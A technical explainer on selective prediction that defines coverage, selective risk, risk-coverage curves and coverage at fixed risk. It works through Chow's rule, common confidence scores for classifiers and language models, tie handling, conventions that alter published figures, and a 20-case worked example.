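# Risk-Coverage Curves and Coverage at Fixed Risk: Measuring the Quality of a Model's Uncertainty

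## Models that may decline to answer: confidence, risk and coverage

In selective prediction, a model answers some cases and declines the rest. Older work calls this "classification with a reject option", and declining is also called abstention, rejection or deferral. A declined case usually goes to a person or to a stronger, more expensive model. Selective prediction makes sense wherever a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one, and how much more depends on the use. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) contrasts a coding system, which may accept a doubtful patch because later tests will catch the errors, with an assistant that answers blind users' questions about images, which can act only on answers with very high confidence.

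Coverage and selective risk together describe a model that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of all cases that the model answers. Selective risk is its average loss, usually its error rate, on those answered cases. Neither is very informative alone. For example, a model can reach a very low selective risk by answering almost no cases.

### Predictor, score and threshold

The standard set-up for neural networks comes from Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. It starts from an ordinary predictor $f$, which gives an answer $f(x)$ for every input $x$. A second function $\kappa$ attaches a number to each answer, the confidence score. The user then picks a threshold $\theta$, and the model answers when the score reaches it:

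$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (answer)} & \text{if } \kappa(x) \ge \theta \\ 0 \text{ (abstain)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Write $\ell(f(x), y)$ for the loss when the true answer is $y$. For the error rate this loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ are then

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi},$$

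where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the population from which the cases come. On a test set, both reduce to counting. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and 600 of its answers score above the threshold, 12 of them wrong. Its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 12/600, or 2%. Raising the threshold can only lower coverage or leave it where it was. Selective risk usually falls as well, though nothing guarantees it, and plotting one against the other as the threshold moves gives the risk-coverage curve.

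The score need not be a probability, because only the order of the scores matters. If we double every score, or square every score when all are positive, and adjust the threshold to match, the model answers exactly the same cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe the ideal score as one that never ranks a prediction with a higher loss above one with a lower loss. For error rate, this means ranking every right answer above every wrong one. They add that nobody can expect to have such a score. Here, ranking quality means how close a real score comes to this ideal.

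"Coverage" has another meaning in statistics, and the two are easy to confuse. The coverage of a 95% confidence interval is how often intervals built that way contain the true value. Similarly, in conformal prediction, which outputs a set of candidate labels instead of a single one, coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. In selective prediction, 90% coverage means only that the model answered 90 cases in 100, and those answers could all be wrong. Rabanser (2025) uses both meanings in one chapter of *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on selective prediction.

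### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, some of which are ambiguous because of worn type and noise. He gave the machine an extra output, "reject", and assigned a loss to every possible outcome. The loss could differ between mistakes, because reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The best machine picks the output with the lowest expected loss.

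With one cost for all errors the rule becomes very simple, and this is the form that Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, analysed. Let $W_c$, $W_r$ and $W_e$ be the costs of a correct answer, a rejection and an error, in rising order. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the most likely class given the input. Answering with that class has expected cost $W_c\, m(x) + W_e\,(1 - m(x))$, while abstaining costs $W_r$. Answering is therefore the better choice when

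$$1 - m(x) \le t, \qquad t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}.$$

If a correct answer has zero loss and an abstention has a tenth of the loss of an error, then $t = 0.1$ and the model should abstain whenever its most probable class has a probability below 0.9. With two classes, the most probable class has a probability of at least one half, so the model should never abstain if the loss for an abstention is more than half the loss for an error.

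Every case that passes this test has a chance of error of at most $t$. The selective risk is the average over these cases, so it is also at most $t$ and normally lower. For example, with $t = 0.1$, if the best class has a probability of exactly 0.9 in half of the accepted cases and 1 in the other half, the selective risk is 5%. A probability cut-off of 0.99 therefore does not generally give a selective risk of 1%, even if the model's probabilities are perfect. A user who can tolerate 1% errors on average could set the cut-off lower and answer more cases.

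Chow also worked out how many correct answers are lost for each further error avoided. When $t$ falls slightly, the newly rejected cases each have a chance of error of about $t$. Rejecting a hundred such cases at $t = 0.1$ avoids about ten errors and discards about ninety correct answers. The number of correct answers lost per error avoided is lowest for the first rejections and becomes very high for the last few errors. The error rate at $t$ can therefore be computed from the rejection rates alone, without labels, by adding up these small steps from zero to $t$. This holds only if the probabilities are exact, so Chow proposed using it to check them. If the error rate computed from the assumed probabilities disagrees with the observed one, the assumptions need revising.

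Readers of the older papers need to distinguish Chow's error rate from selective risk. Chow divides the number of errors by all cases, including rejected ones. In the example of 1,000 questions, his error rate would be 1.2%, while the selective risk is 2%. Dividing his error rate by coverage gives the selective risk.

### From costs to a trade of risk against coverage

Chow's rule requires the true probabilities and a penalty for abstaining, which users rarely have. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped both requirements. They adopted the name "selective classification", defined coverage and risk as above, and asked which pairs of risk and coverage a learner can achieve from only a finite training sample.

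El-Yaniv and Wiener's answers concern a noise-free setting, in which at least one of the rules the learner considers labels every case correctly. A learner can sometimes reach a risk of exactly zero in this setting. It keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers only where all of them agree. The true rule is among them, so a unanimous answer cannot be wrong. For a finite collection of rules, the share of cases this strategy declines shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the training sample. For infinite collections, this guarantee on coverage can fail. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which any learner of linear classifiers must decline every case to guarantee zero risk. Their best strategy uses unanimity rather than a threshold on a graded score, so the familiar thresholding method is not always optimal.

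Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the risk-coverage view to deep networks. They preferred it to assigning a penalty for abstaining because such a penalty can be hard to set, for example when a car's autopilot disengages. A target such as "at most 2% errors" is easier to state, and they gave a procedure for choosing a threshold that meets such a target with high probability.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compared three ways of posing the problem. The first, used by Chow, sets a penalty for abstaining. The second caps the selective risk and maximizes coverage, and the third sets a minimum coverage and minimizes selective risk. They proved that all three lead to the same prediction strategy, which ranks cases by their expected loss given the input and declines those with the highest loss.

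### Why the highest class probability is the best score, if it is exact

When risk is measured by error rate, the expected loss on a case is the probability that the answer is wrong. If the model answers with the most likely class and its probabilities are exact, this is one minus the highest class probability. Suppose a selective model accepts a hundred cases where the highest class probability is 0.7 and declines a hundred where it is 0.9. Swapping the two groups leaves coverage unchanged and cuts the expected number of errors from thirty to ten. The selection is optimal when no such swap is left, which means the model accepts the cases where the highest class probability is largest. This holds at every level of coverage, so the highest class probability is an optimal score at every threshold.

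Any score that ranks cases by their true chance of being right works as well as the exact probabilities, but real models often fail to produce even this ranking. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) shows how bad this failure can get. Cattelan and Silva tested 84 pretrained classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the highest class probability as the confidence score, one of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never had a selective risk below 5% at any coverage. After they tuned the score, without retraining the network, it could answer 55.3% of cases at a 2% error rate. The network's outputs already contained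 the information needed to separate easy images from hard ones, but the usual score didn't capture it.

### Scores in common use

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which one can read as class probabilities. The cheapest scores come straight from these:

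- **Highest class probability**, $\max_k p_k$. Other names are softmax response and maximum softmax probability.
- **Margin**, the gap between the two highest class probabilities, or between the two highest logits.
- **Entropy**, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is large when the probability is spread over many classes. Its negative serves as the confidence score.

The highest class probability, the margin and entropy can rank inputs differently. For example, a model with eleven classes might give one input probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for three classes, and another input 0.50 for one class and 0.05 for each of the other ten. The highest class probability is the same for both inputs. By margin, the model is much more confident on the second (0.45 against 0.01), but by entropy it is more confident on the first (0.74 against 1.84, with natural logarithms). If the probabilities are exact,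 each answer has an even chance of being wrong, so the two inputs should rank equally when risk is measured by error rate.

Other confidence scores combine several predictions for the same input. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off, and a large variance in the output indicates low confidence. The extra computation does not always produce a better ranking. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, Geifman and El-Yaniv measured 10% error using the highest class probability as the score and more than 20% using dropout.

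Confidence is harder to measure for language models, because they write their answers word by word and there may be no fixed list of classes. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that for image captions you cannot normalise over all possible sentences, and that several different captions may be equally right. The likelihood of the generated text is still available, but Rodriguez and Rohrbach list reasons to distrust it. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers weakens the link between likelihood and correctness. When a model reasons at length before answering, the likelihood of the final answer mostly reflects whether that answer fits the reasoning already written.

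One substitute is agreement between samples, measured by asking the model the same question many times and taking the share of samples that give the most common answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the entries, but its most common answer was wrong on 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, was wrong on 28% of the entries where it reached that level of agreement. For every model Ding tested, agreement gave some information about correctness, but too little to justify accepting an answer on agreement alone.

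A separately trained correctness predictor takes the question and the answer, or the model's internal activations, and estimates whether the answer is right. It is trained directly on correctness, which is what the confidence score should rank answers by. The objections are that it must relearn much of what the answering model has already learned, that it adds computation, and that many versions need internal signals that the owners of proprietary models do not expose.

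Stated confidence, a number the model writes next to its answer, is the simplest confidence score to obtain. Without special training these numbers are poor, and they cluster on round values such as 0.8 and 0.9, which leaves large groups of answers that no threshold can separate. Rodriguez and Rohrbach found that training with rewards that push each number towards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one tends to polarise the scores and so erase the differences among the most confident answers. Their method rewards the model when a score falls on the correct side of a threshold computed from many answers together.

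No confidence score is best for every model and task, so a score needs to be tested on the model and task it will be used for. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports that stated confidence ranked individual factual claims by the open model gpt-oss-120b better than scores based on token probabilities did. Ding found no clear winner between stated confidence, agreement and the model's own probability that its answer is true on 50 GPQA questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) examines a related score, in which the model checks its own answer in a second step. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen-7B's error at 80% coverage was 27.1% with this check and 36.9% with average token likelihood. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the check gave worse results for two other models.

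### Accuracy, negative log-likelihood and calibration

Three older measures appear alongside coverage throughout the literature. The first is accuracy, the share of all cases the model gets right. It equals one minus the error rate at full coverage and does not depend on confidence scores.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average, over all $N$ cases, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer:

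$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a case where the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and a case where it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 80% of the cases where it states a probability of 0.8. Calibration is defined only for probabilities, so a score such as a gap between logits must be converted to a probability before its calibration can be assessed.

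## How a risk-coverage curve is built from a test set

On a test set, the risk-coverage curve is a finite set of points. Moving the threshold between two neighbouring scores doesn't change which cases the model answers, so a test set of $n$ cases has at most $n$ thresholds worth trying. One pass through the cases, sorted by score, is enough to compute the risk and coverage at every threshold.

### The algorithm

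1. Run the model on all $n$ test cases without letting it abstain, and store each answer with its confidence score.
2. Compare each answer with the true one. Record a loss of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. Sort the cases by confidence score, highest first.
4. Go down the sorted list and keep a running count of the errors.
5. For every $k$ from 1 to $n$, plot a point at coverage $k/n$ and at a risk equal to the errors among the top $k$ cases divided by $k$.

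If $e_{(i)}$ is the loss of the case in position $i$ of the sorted list, the height of the curve at coverage $k/n$ is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}.$$

The model runs only once per case. Sorting the $n$ cases then takes on the order of $n \log n$ operations, and keeping a running count of errors adds $n$ more. For a million cases, that is about 20 million operations, whereas recounting the errors from scratch at each threshold would take about a trillion.

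Some papers replace the confidence score with an uncertainty score, which is higher for predictions that are more likely to be wrong. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a comparison of scores for image classifiers, uses such a score and therefore sorts predictions from lowest to highest. Sorting from highest to lowest would put the worst predictions first. If a curve starts far above the model's overall error rate and slopes down towards it, the predictions may have been sorted in the wrong order.

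### Twenty predictions ranked in two ways

Suppose a classifier answers 20 test cases and gets 14 right, for an error rate of 30%. Two confidence scores rank these predictions differently. The six errors are at positions 3, 12, 15, 17, 19 and 20 in ranking A, and at positions 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 20 in ranking B. The last column of the table gives the risk for the oracle ranking, which places all 14 correct predictions first.

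| Answered ($k$) | Coverage | Errors, A | Risk, A | Errors, B | Risk, B | Risk, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 15% | 1 | 33.3% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 1 | 25.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 25% | 1 | 20.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 30% | 1 | 16.7% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 35% | 1 | 14.3% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 40% | 1 | 12.5% | 1 | 12.5% | 0% |
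| 9 | 45% | 1 | 11.1% | 2 | 22.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 10.0% | 3 | 30.0% | 0% |
| 11 | 55% | 1 | 9.1% | 4 | 36.4% | 0% |
| 12 | 60% | 2 | 16.7% | 5 | 41.7% | 0% |
| 13 | 65% | 2 | 15.4% | 5 | 38.5% | 0% |
| 14 | 70% | 2 | 14.3% | 5 | 35.7% | 0% |
| 15 | 75% | 3 | 20.0% | 5 | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| 16 | 80% | 3 | 18.8% | 5 | 31.3% | 12.5% |
| 17 | 85% | 4 | 23.5% | 5 | 29.4% | 17.6% |
| 18 | 90% | 4 | 22.2% | 5 | 27.8% | 22.2% |
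| 19 | 95% | 5 | 26.3% | 5 | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| 20 | 100% | 6 | 30.0% | 6 | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The two curves cross at 40% coverage, where each ranking has one error among eight answers. B has the lower risk from 15% to 35% coverage, and A has the lower risk from 45% to 90%. They end at the same point because full coverage includes every case. The better score depends on the coverage needed. B is better for answering a third of the cases, where it makes no errors, and A is better for answering 60% of them, where its risk is 16.7% against B's 41.7%.

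Real scores produce such conflicts too. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) compares a model's raw score with the margin between its top two candidates. In one test, on linking names in text to database entries, the margin does better over the whole curve, but the raw score is 8.2 percentage points ahead at the single operating point the study uses. The study treats that gap as unresolved.

### The oracle curve and the random curve

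Two reference curves help in judging a real one. The oracle curve stays at zero until the correct predictions run out, and then rises to the overall error rate. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) gives the example of a classifier with an error rate of 0.29, whose oracle curve leaves zero at a coverage of 0.71. With an overall error rate $e$, the oracle's risk at any coverage $c$ above $1-e$ is

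$$\frac{c - (1-e)}{c}.$$

For a fixed set of predictions, no confidence score can do better than this. In the example of 20 predictions, a model that answers 90% of the cases has a risk of at least 22.2%, because only 14 predictions are correct and so at least 4 of the 18 answers must be wrong. Ranking A reaches that minimum because the two cases it ranks last are both errors. Lowering the risk further at that coverage would require a more accurate classifier.

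The other reference is a random ranking. Any $k$ cases are equally likely to come first, so the expected risk equals the overall error rate at every coverage, and the curve is a horizontal line, here at 30%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from their mass spectra, uses this line as a baseline. Ranking B's curve lies above the line from 55% to 80% coverage, so in that range a user would make fewer errors on average by choosing cases at random than by using the score.

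The line is flat only on average. The curve from a single random shuffle of the 20 cases varies around it, with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points at five answers, 11 at ten and 6 at fifteen. About 4% of shuffles match ranking B in having no error in the first seven places. An error-free start on a test set this small is therefore only modest evidence that the score works.

### Why the curve is jagged and sometimes falls

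When the model accepts one more case, with loss $e$, the risk changes from $R_k$ to

$$R_{k+1} = R_k + \frac{e - R_k}{k+1}.$$

Adding one case to the $k$ already covered changes the risk by at most $1/(k+1)$, which is large at the left end of the curve, where $k$ is small. In ranking A, the error at position 3 raises the risk by 33 percentage points, while the error at position 20 raises it by less than four. The first point of any curve for error rate is either 0% or 100%. The left end is jagged even on large test sets, because its first few points are always computed from only a few cases.

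Statistics taken from the left end of the curve are fragile for the same reason. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) tested image classifiers on 917 pictures of cervical cells. The best single network made no errors up to 18.3% coverage, and an ensemble of two networks made none up to 72.8%. Each figure depends on the position of one image, the first one misclassified. At 18.3% coverage the single network had answered about 168 cases, so its first error raised the risk to only about 0.6%. In the 20-case example, coverage before the first error is 10% for A and 35% for B, although A has the lower risk over most of the range.

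By the same formula, each correct answer after the first error lowers the risk, so a curve can go down as coverage grows. Ranking B's risk falls from 41.7% at 12 answers to 26.3% at 19, so a user who raised the threshold to abstain on those seven extra cases would increase the error rate. Such a drop may be due to chance on a small test set, but on a large one it means that the score ranks badly in that range, because answers near the threshold are more accurate than the average of those above it.

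*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) shows that risk must fall as a model abstains more if the confidence score ranks cases by their chance of being right. Its experiments tested six language models on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, with a score based on how clearly the evidence supports or contradicts an answer. The score did not rank cases this way, and all six models had a higher risk at 80% coverage than at full coverage. For flan-t5-large, the most accurate of them, the risk was 44% at full coverage, 45.1% at 90% and 46.3% at 80%. These figures imply that it was wrong on about 35% of the fifth of cases where it was least confident, and on 46% of the rest. Every model's average risk over all coverages was lower than its risk at full coverage, so risk does fall at lower coverage. But the paper's statement that risk consistently declines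 with coverage does not hold between full and 80% coverage, the range that matters to a user who wants most questions answered.

### Tied scores

The algorithm assumes that no two cases have the same score. A threshold cannot separate tied cases, so the model must accept or decline all of them together. Suppose the five cases at positions 11 to 15 of ranking A all had a score of 0.8. Two of them are errors. A threshold could then produce 10 answers with a risk of 10% or 15 answers with a risk of 20%, so the curve should have points at these two coverages and none between them.

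Code that ignores ties still produces points there, and their height depends on how the sort orders the tied cases. The risk at 13 answers would be 7.7% if the three correct cases came first, but 23.1% if the two errors did. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025), a study of finding mistakes in databases of linked facts, uses a score with only three possible values and warns that sorting tied cases by correctness would artificially improve the risk. This can also happen unintentionally, for instance if the test file lists easy cases before hard ones. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* breaks ties by each case's position in the data, which is reproducible but arbitrary.

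Sometimes a comparison requires an exact coverage that falls inside a block of ties. The remedy then is to average over all orders within the block. If $b$ cases with $E_b$ errors come before a block of $m$ tied cases containing $e$ errors, the expected risk after accepting $j$ of the block at random is

$$\frac{E_b + j\,e/m}{b + j}.$$

For 13 answers in the example, this gives $(1 + 3 \times 2/5)/13$, or 16.9%. A real system can achieve this risk on average by accepting tied cases at random. Gogulapati computes the curve this way so that the order of tied cases in the data doesn't affect it.

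Ties matter especially for language models, because the confidence stated in their output, in words or numbers, clusters on round values. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of confidence, but its formula for the curve assumes there are no ties, which is often false.

*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) shows how ties can distort a comparison between two methods. Cochran trained a filter to predict whether a language model's answer was right. One of its inputs was the agreement between five sampled answers, which can take only a few values. Cochran meant to compare the filter with a simpler rule at the same coverage, but in one test the simpler rule accepted 59.3% of cases while the filter accepted 87.3%, because its threshold let in whole blocks of tied cases. Across eight combinations of model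 and test set, the filter's advantage in this first analysis was never clearly different from zero. Cochran then accepted exactly the intended number of cases, breaking ties at random and averaging over 100 draws, and four of the eight advantages became clearly positive. Cochran chose this tie rule only after discovering the problem, but the rule ignores which answers are right.

### Partial credit and graded answers

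*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* defines the curve for any nonnegative loss, not just 0 or 1. The risk at each point is the average loss of the $k$ most confident cases. This covers tasks such as predicting a rating, where a small error can have a smaller loss than a large one. For example, if five answers, from most to least confident, have losses of 0, 0.2, 0, 0.5 and 1, the risks are 0%, 10%, 6.7%, 17.5% and 34%.

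When answers can be partly wrong, the oracle ranking sorts the cases by increasing loss, and its curve rises above zero once all the perfect answers have been included. The vertical axis also changes meaning. A risk of 10% could mean that one answer in ten is completely wrong or that every answer is slightly wrong, and the difference may matter a lot to someone relying on the answers.

For text written by a language model, someone first has to decide whether each answer is right. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that compares the final answer with a reference. The rest of the construction is the same, but the choice of which text to grade can change the curve considerably. In Cochran's experiments, the model reasons in steps and then samples five final answers. The confidence score measures how much these five agree, and in the main analysis Cochran grades the most common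 one. Cochran also re-graded 100 competition mathematics problems using the answer in the model's original chain of reasoning. The two sets of grades agreed on 85% of the problems, but the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 0.772 to 0.698. Part of the score's apparent quality came from using the same five samples for both the score and the grade.

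The evaluation also needs a rule for unfinished and unreadable answers. One model in the same study solved only 34% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, far below its real ability, because a length limit cut off much of its reasoning before it reached an answer. For a different model, Cochran had to exclude 14% of the problems because they yielded too few readable steps to compute a score. That model's reported coverage of 69.3% is a share of the remaining 1,134 problems, and it falls to about 60% as a share of all 1,319. By the definition of coverage, cases without a score belong in the denominator and should count as declined.

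### Conventions that change published numbers

At zero coverage the model answers nothing, so the risk would be zero divided by zero. Gogulapati leaves it undefined rather than setting it to zero. Most implementations start at $k = 1$ but differ in what they do next. These differences mainly affect the area under the curve, the average risk over all coverages, which many papers publish instead of the curve.

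Albzour and Lam state how they calculate the area under the curve. They join the points with straight lines from a coverage of $1/n$ to 1, then divide the area underneath by the width of that range, $1 - 1/n$. They note that the division makes the values slightly larger. With about 183 test images in each of their five folds (the parts of the data that take turns as the test set), the increase is around half a percent.

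The choice matters much more on very small test sets. TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.risk_coverage*, part of a free software library, includes an example with three predictions, of which only the least confident is wrong. The risks are 0, 0 and 1/3. The formula in the documentation takes their plain average, which is 0.111. The code joins the points with straight lines, applies the same division as Albzour and Lam, and returns 0.083. The library's plotting function omits the division, so it would label the same curve 0.056.

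Interpolating risk with a straight line is also slightly wrong inside a block of ties. In the earlier example, a line from 10% risk at 10 answers to 20% at 15 gives 16% at 13 answers, but the expected risk there is 16.9%. The expected number of errors grows linearly, so it is better to interpolate the errors and then divide by the number of answers.

Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, interpolates errors in this way but plots generalized risk, which, like Chow's error rate, is the number of errors divided by the number of all cases. This curve cannot fall as coverage grows, because accepting another case cannot remove an error. Ranking B's curve would reach 25% at 12 answers, stay there up to 19 and end at 30%, so it would not show that the error rate among answered cases falls from 41.7% to 26.3%. Kuboyama also warns that computing the area from the height at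 the right-hand end of each step, without interpolation, can change which model has the smaller area. This method increases the area by the overall error rate divided by $2n$, which penalizes the less accurate model slightly more.

The range of coverages can also decide a comparison. B has a much lower average risk than A over the first eight rows of the table, but A has the lower average over all 20. Cochran ran into this problem when trying to reproduce a paper by Zhao that reported areas without stating their range. Zhao's signal was a flag for whether the model's answers became steadily more consistent as it reasoned. Cochran compared it with a simpler score, the spread of the sampled answers at the last step. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school arithmetic, the simpler score had the better (smaller) area over the full curve, 0.126 against 0.131. When Cochran stopped at 73.7% coverage, a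 level used in Zhao's paper, the flag was better, 0.110 against 0.119. Some of the figures in Zhao's paper fit the shorter range and others do not, so it is unclear which range Zhao used.

Pooling predictions across folds can also change the result. Albzour and Lam computed a separate curve for each fold and another for all 917 predictions together. Averaged over the folds, the area was 0.0045 for the single network and about half that, 0.0022, for the ensemble. On the pooled curve, the single network's area was 0.0072 and the ensemble's was less than a third of that, at 0.0020. Albzour and Lam adjusted the confidence scores separately in each fold, so a score of 0.95 did not mean quite the same thing in every fold, but pooling ranked all the scores on one scale. They drew their statistical conclusions from the separate folds and used the pooled curve for the plot.

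Software also has to round when the requested coverage is not a whole number of cases. Gogulapati and TorchUncertainty round up, *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* rounds down, and Cochran rounds to the nearest whole number. At 72% coverage of the 20 predictions, ranking A has a risk of 14.3% if we round down to 14 answers and 20% if we round up to 15. With thousands of test cases, the difference is usually negligible.

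The axes vary between papers. Some plots show the share of declined cases on the horizontal axis, which flips the curve left to right, and some show accuracy on the vertical axis, which turns it upside down. Neither choice changes the results, but a lower curve is better only when the vertical axis shows risk.

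## Coverage at a fixed risk level

Coverage at risk $r$, written C@$r$, is the largest share of cases that a model can answer while keeping its selective risk at or below $r$. If $\phi(\theta)$ and $R(\theta)$ are the coverage and selective risk at threshold $\theta$, then

$$\text{C@}r = \max\{\phi(\theta) : R(\theta) \le r\}.$$

Coverage at risk $r$ on a test set of $n$ cases is the largest $k/n$ for which $R_k \le r$. A C@1% of 30% means that 30% is the largest share of the cases that the model can answer, at any threshold, with at most one error per hundred answers.

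The measure has several names. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), a comparison of 523 ImageNet classifiers, fixes the accuracy instead of the risk and calls this a selective accuracy constraint (SAC). An accuracy of 99% is a risk of 1%, so coverage at a SAC of 99% is C@1%. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) writes C@2% as SAC@98. Other papers use the terms "coverage at target risk" or "coverage at target accuracy".

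### Reading the figure off the curve

In the example of 20 predictions, ranking A has a C@5% of 10%, because its risk is zero for the first two answers and stays above 5% after that. Its C@10% is 55% and its C@20% is 80%. Ranking B has a C@5% and a C@10% of 35%, and a C@20% of 40%. B is therefore much better for a user who tolerates an error rate of 5%, and A is better for one who tolerates 10% or 20%.

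A running total gives the same results and shows how strict a risk level is. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) adds $1-r$ for every accepted wrong answer and subtracts $r$ for every accepted right one. The selective risk is at most $r$ exactly when the total is zero or less, so C@$r$ is the last position in the sorted list where this holds. Offsetting one error takes four right answers at $r$ = 20%, nine at 10%, 19 at 5%, and 99 at 1%. Ranking A has nine right answers and one error after ten cases, which is exactly 10% risk. The eleventh answer is also right, but the twelfth is wrong, and the risk stays above 10% from then on.

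Tied scores can lower coverage at a fixed risk level. If the cases at positions 11 to 15 of ranking A all had the same score, its C@10% would drop from 55% to 50%.

C@$r$ never falls when $r$ rises, even if the risk-coverage curve goes up and down. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, gives a short proof. Every threshold that satisfies a strict limit also satisfies a looser one, so loosening the limit can only add thresholds to choose from. But C@$r$ can jump. For ranking B, it rises from 45% at a risk level of 26% to 95% at 27%, because B's curve comes back down to 26.3% at 19 answers.

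### Largest coverage or first crossing

Some papers use a stricter rule and stop where the curve first rises above $r$, so the limit must hold at the chosen threshold and at every higher one. The two rules give the same coverage on a curve that only rises, but not on ranking A. Its third answer is wrong, which raises the risk to 33.3%. At $r$ = 10%, the stricter rule therefore gives a coverage of 10%, while the maximum coverage that meets the limit is 55%.

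| Risk level $r$ | A, largest coverage | B, largest coverage | A, first crossing | B, first crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 35% | 10% | 35% |
| 10% | 55% | 35% | 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 50% |

With the first-crossing rule, B has higher coverage at every risk level in the table. A paper that reports C@$r$ without stating its rule therefore omits a choice that can reverse a comparison.

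The stricter rule comes from work on choosing thresholds with statistical guarantees. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) replaces the measured risk at each threshold with the highest risk measured at that threshold or any more cautious one. Lin and Dong apply the same idea to their running total, and argue that it removes isolated thresholds that satisfy the limit only by chance. Such thresholds are a real danger when the test set is small and the search covers every threshold. The drawback is that the rule can be more conservative. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows this with a risk curve that has one local bump. The rule picks a more cautious threshold because the high risk at the bump also counts against less cautious thresholds.

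The maximum is the better default for reporting results. A user who answers 55% of cases with ranking A gets an error rate of 9.1%, and is unaffected by the higher error rate at a much higher threshold. The first-crossing rule also depends heavily on the jagged left end of the curve. If the most confident answer in a test set of 10,000 is wrong, the rule gives a coverage of zero at every risk level below 100%. Anyone who uses it needs to ignore the first few answers and report how many they ignored.

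A model may also fail to reach the risk level at any threshold, as EfficientNet-V2-XL did with its usual score for every level below 5%. TorchUncertainty's *CovAtxRisk* returns the maximum coverage when several qualify and "not a number" when none does. Cattelan and Silva plot such models at a coverage of about zero. This choice affects averages. If a model reaches C@1% = 8% in three training runs and misses the level in a fourth, its average is 8% when the software drops the fourth run and 6% when it counts that run as zero. Zero is the sensible value because a model that cannot meet the limit has to decline everything.

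### Fixing the risk or fixing the coverage

The reverse of C@$r$ is to fix the coverage and measure the risk. TorchUncertainty reports both coverage at 5% risk and risk at 80% coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compares methods by their error at several target coverages, from 99% down.

Risk at a fixed coverage and coverage at a fixed risk both come from points on the same curve. Galil and colleagues show the curve of ResNet-18, a small image classifier that is right on about 95% of the pictures in a standard test set, CIFAR-10. Its risk at 80% coverage is about 0.5%, so its C@0.5% is about 80%. Converting one measure to the other like this doesn't work where the curve falls. Ranking B has a risk of 31.3% at 80% coverage, but its C@31.3% is 100%, because answering everything lowers the risk to 30%.

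Whether to fix the risk or the coverage depends on which one the application limits. Fixing the risk suits a user who can say how many wrong answers are tolerable and will accept whatever coverage results, as with an assistant for blind people. Fixing the coverage suits an organisation that can handle only a limited number of declined cases. For example, a laboratory whose staff can re-examine at most a fifth of its samples needs a coverage of at least 80%, and wants the lowest error rate possible at that coverage.

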